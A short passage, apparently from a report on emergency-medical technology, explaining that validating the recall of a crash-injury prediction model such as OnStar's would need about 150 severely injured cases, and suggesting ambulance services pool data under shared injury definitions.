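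The test would have to include enough severely injured people to give a useful estimate of recall. Suppose an ambulance service requires good evidence that recall is above 70%, and the model's true recall is 80%. The test would need about 150 severely injured people for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies above 70%. The latest OnStar assessment included 24. Several services would probably have to pool their cases, which would be easiest if their contracts defined severe injury the same way and allowed them to share the results.
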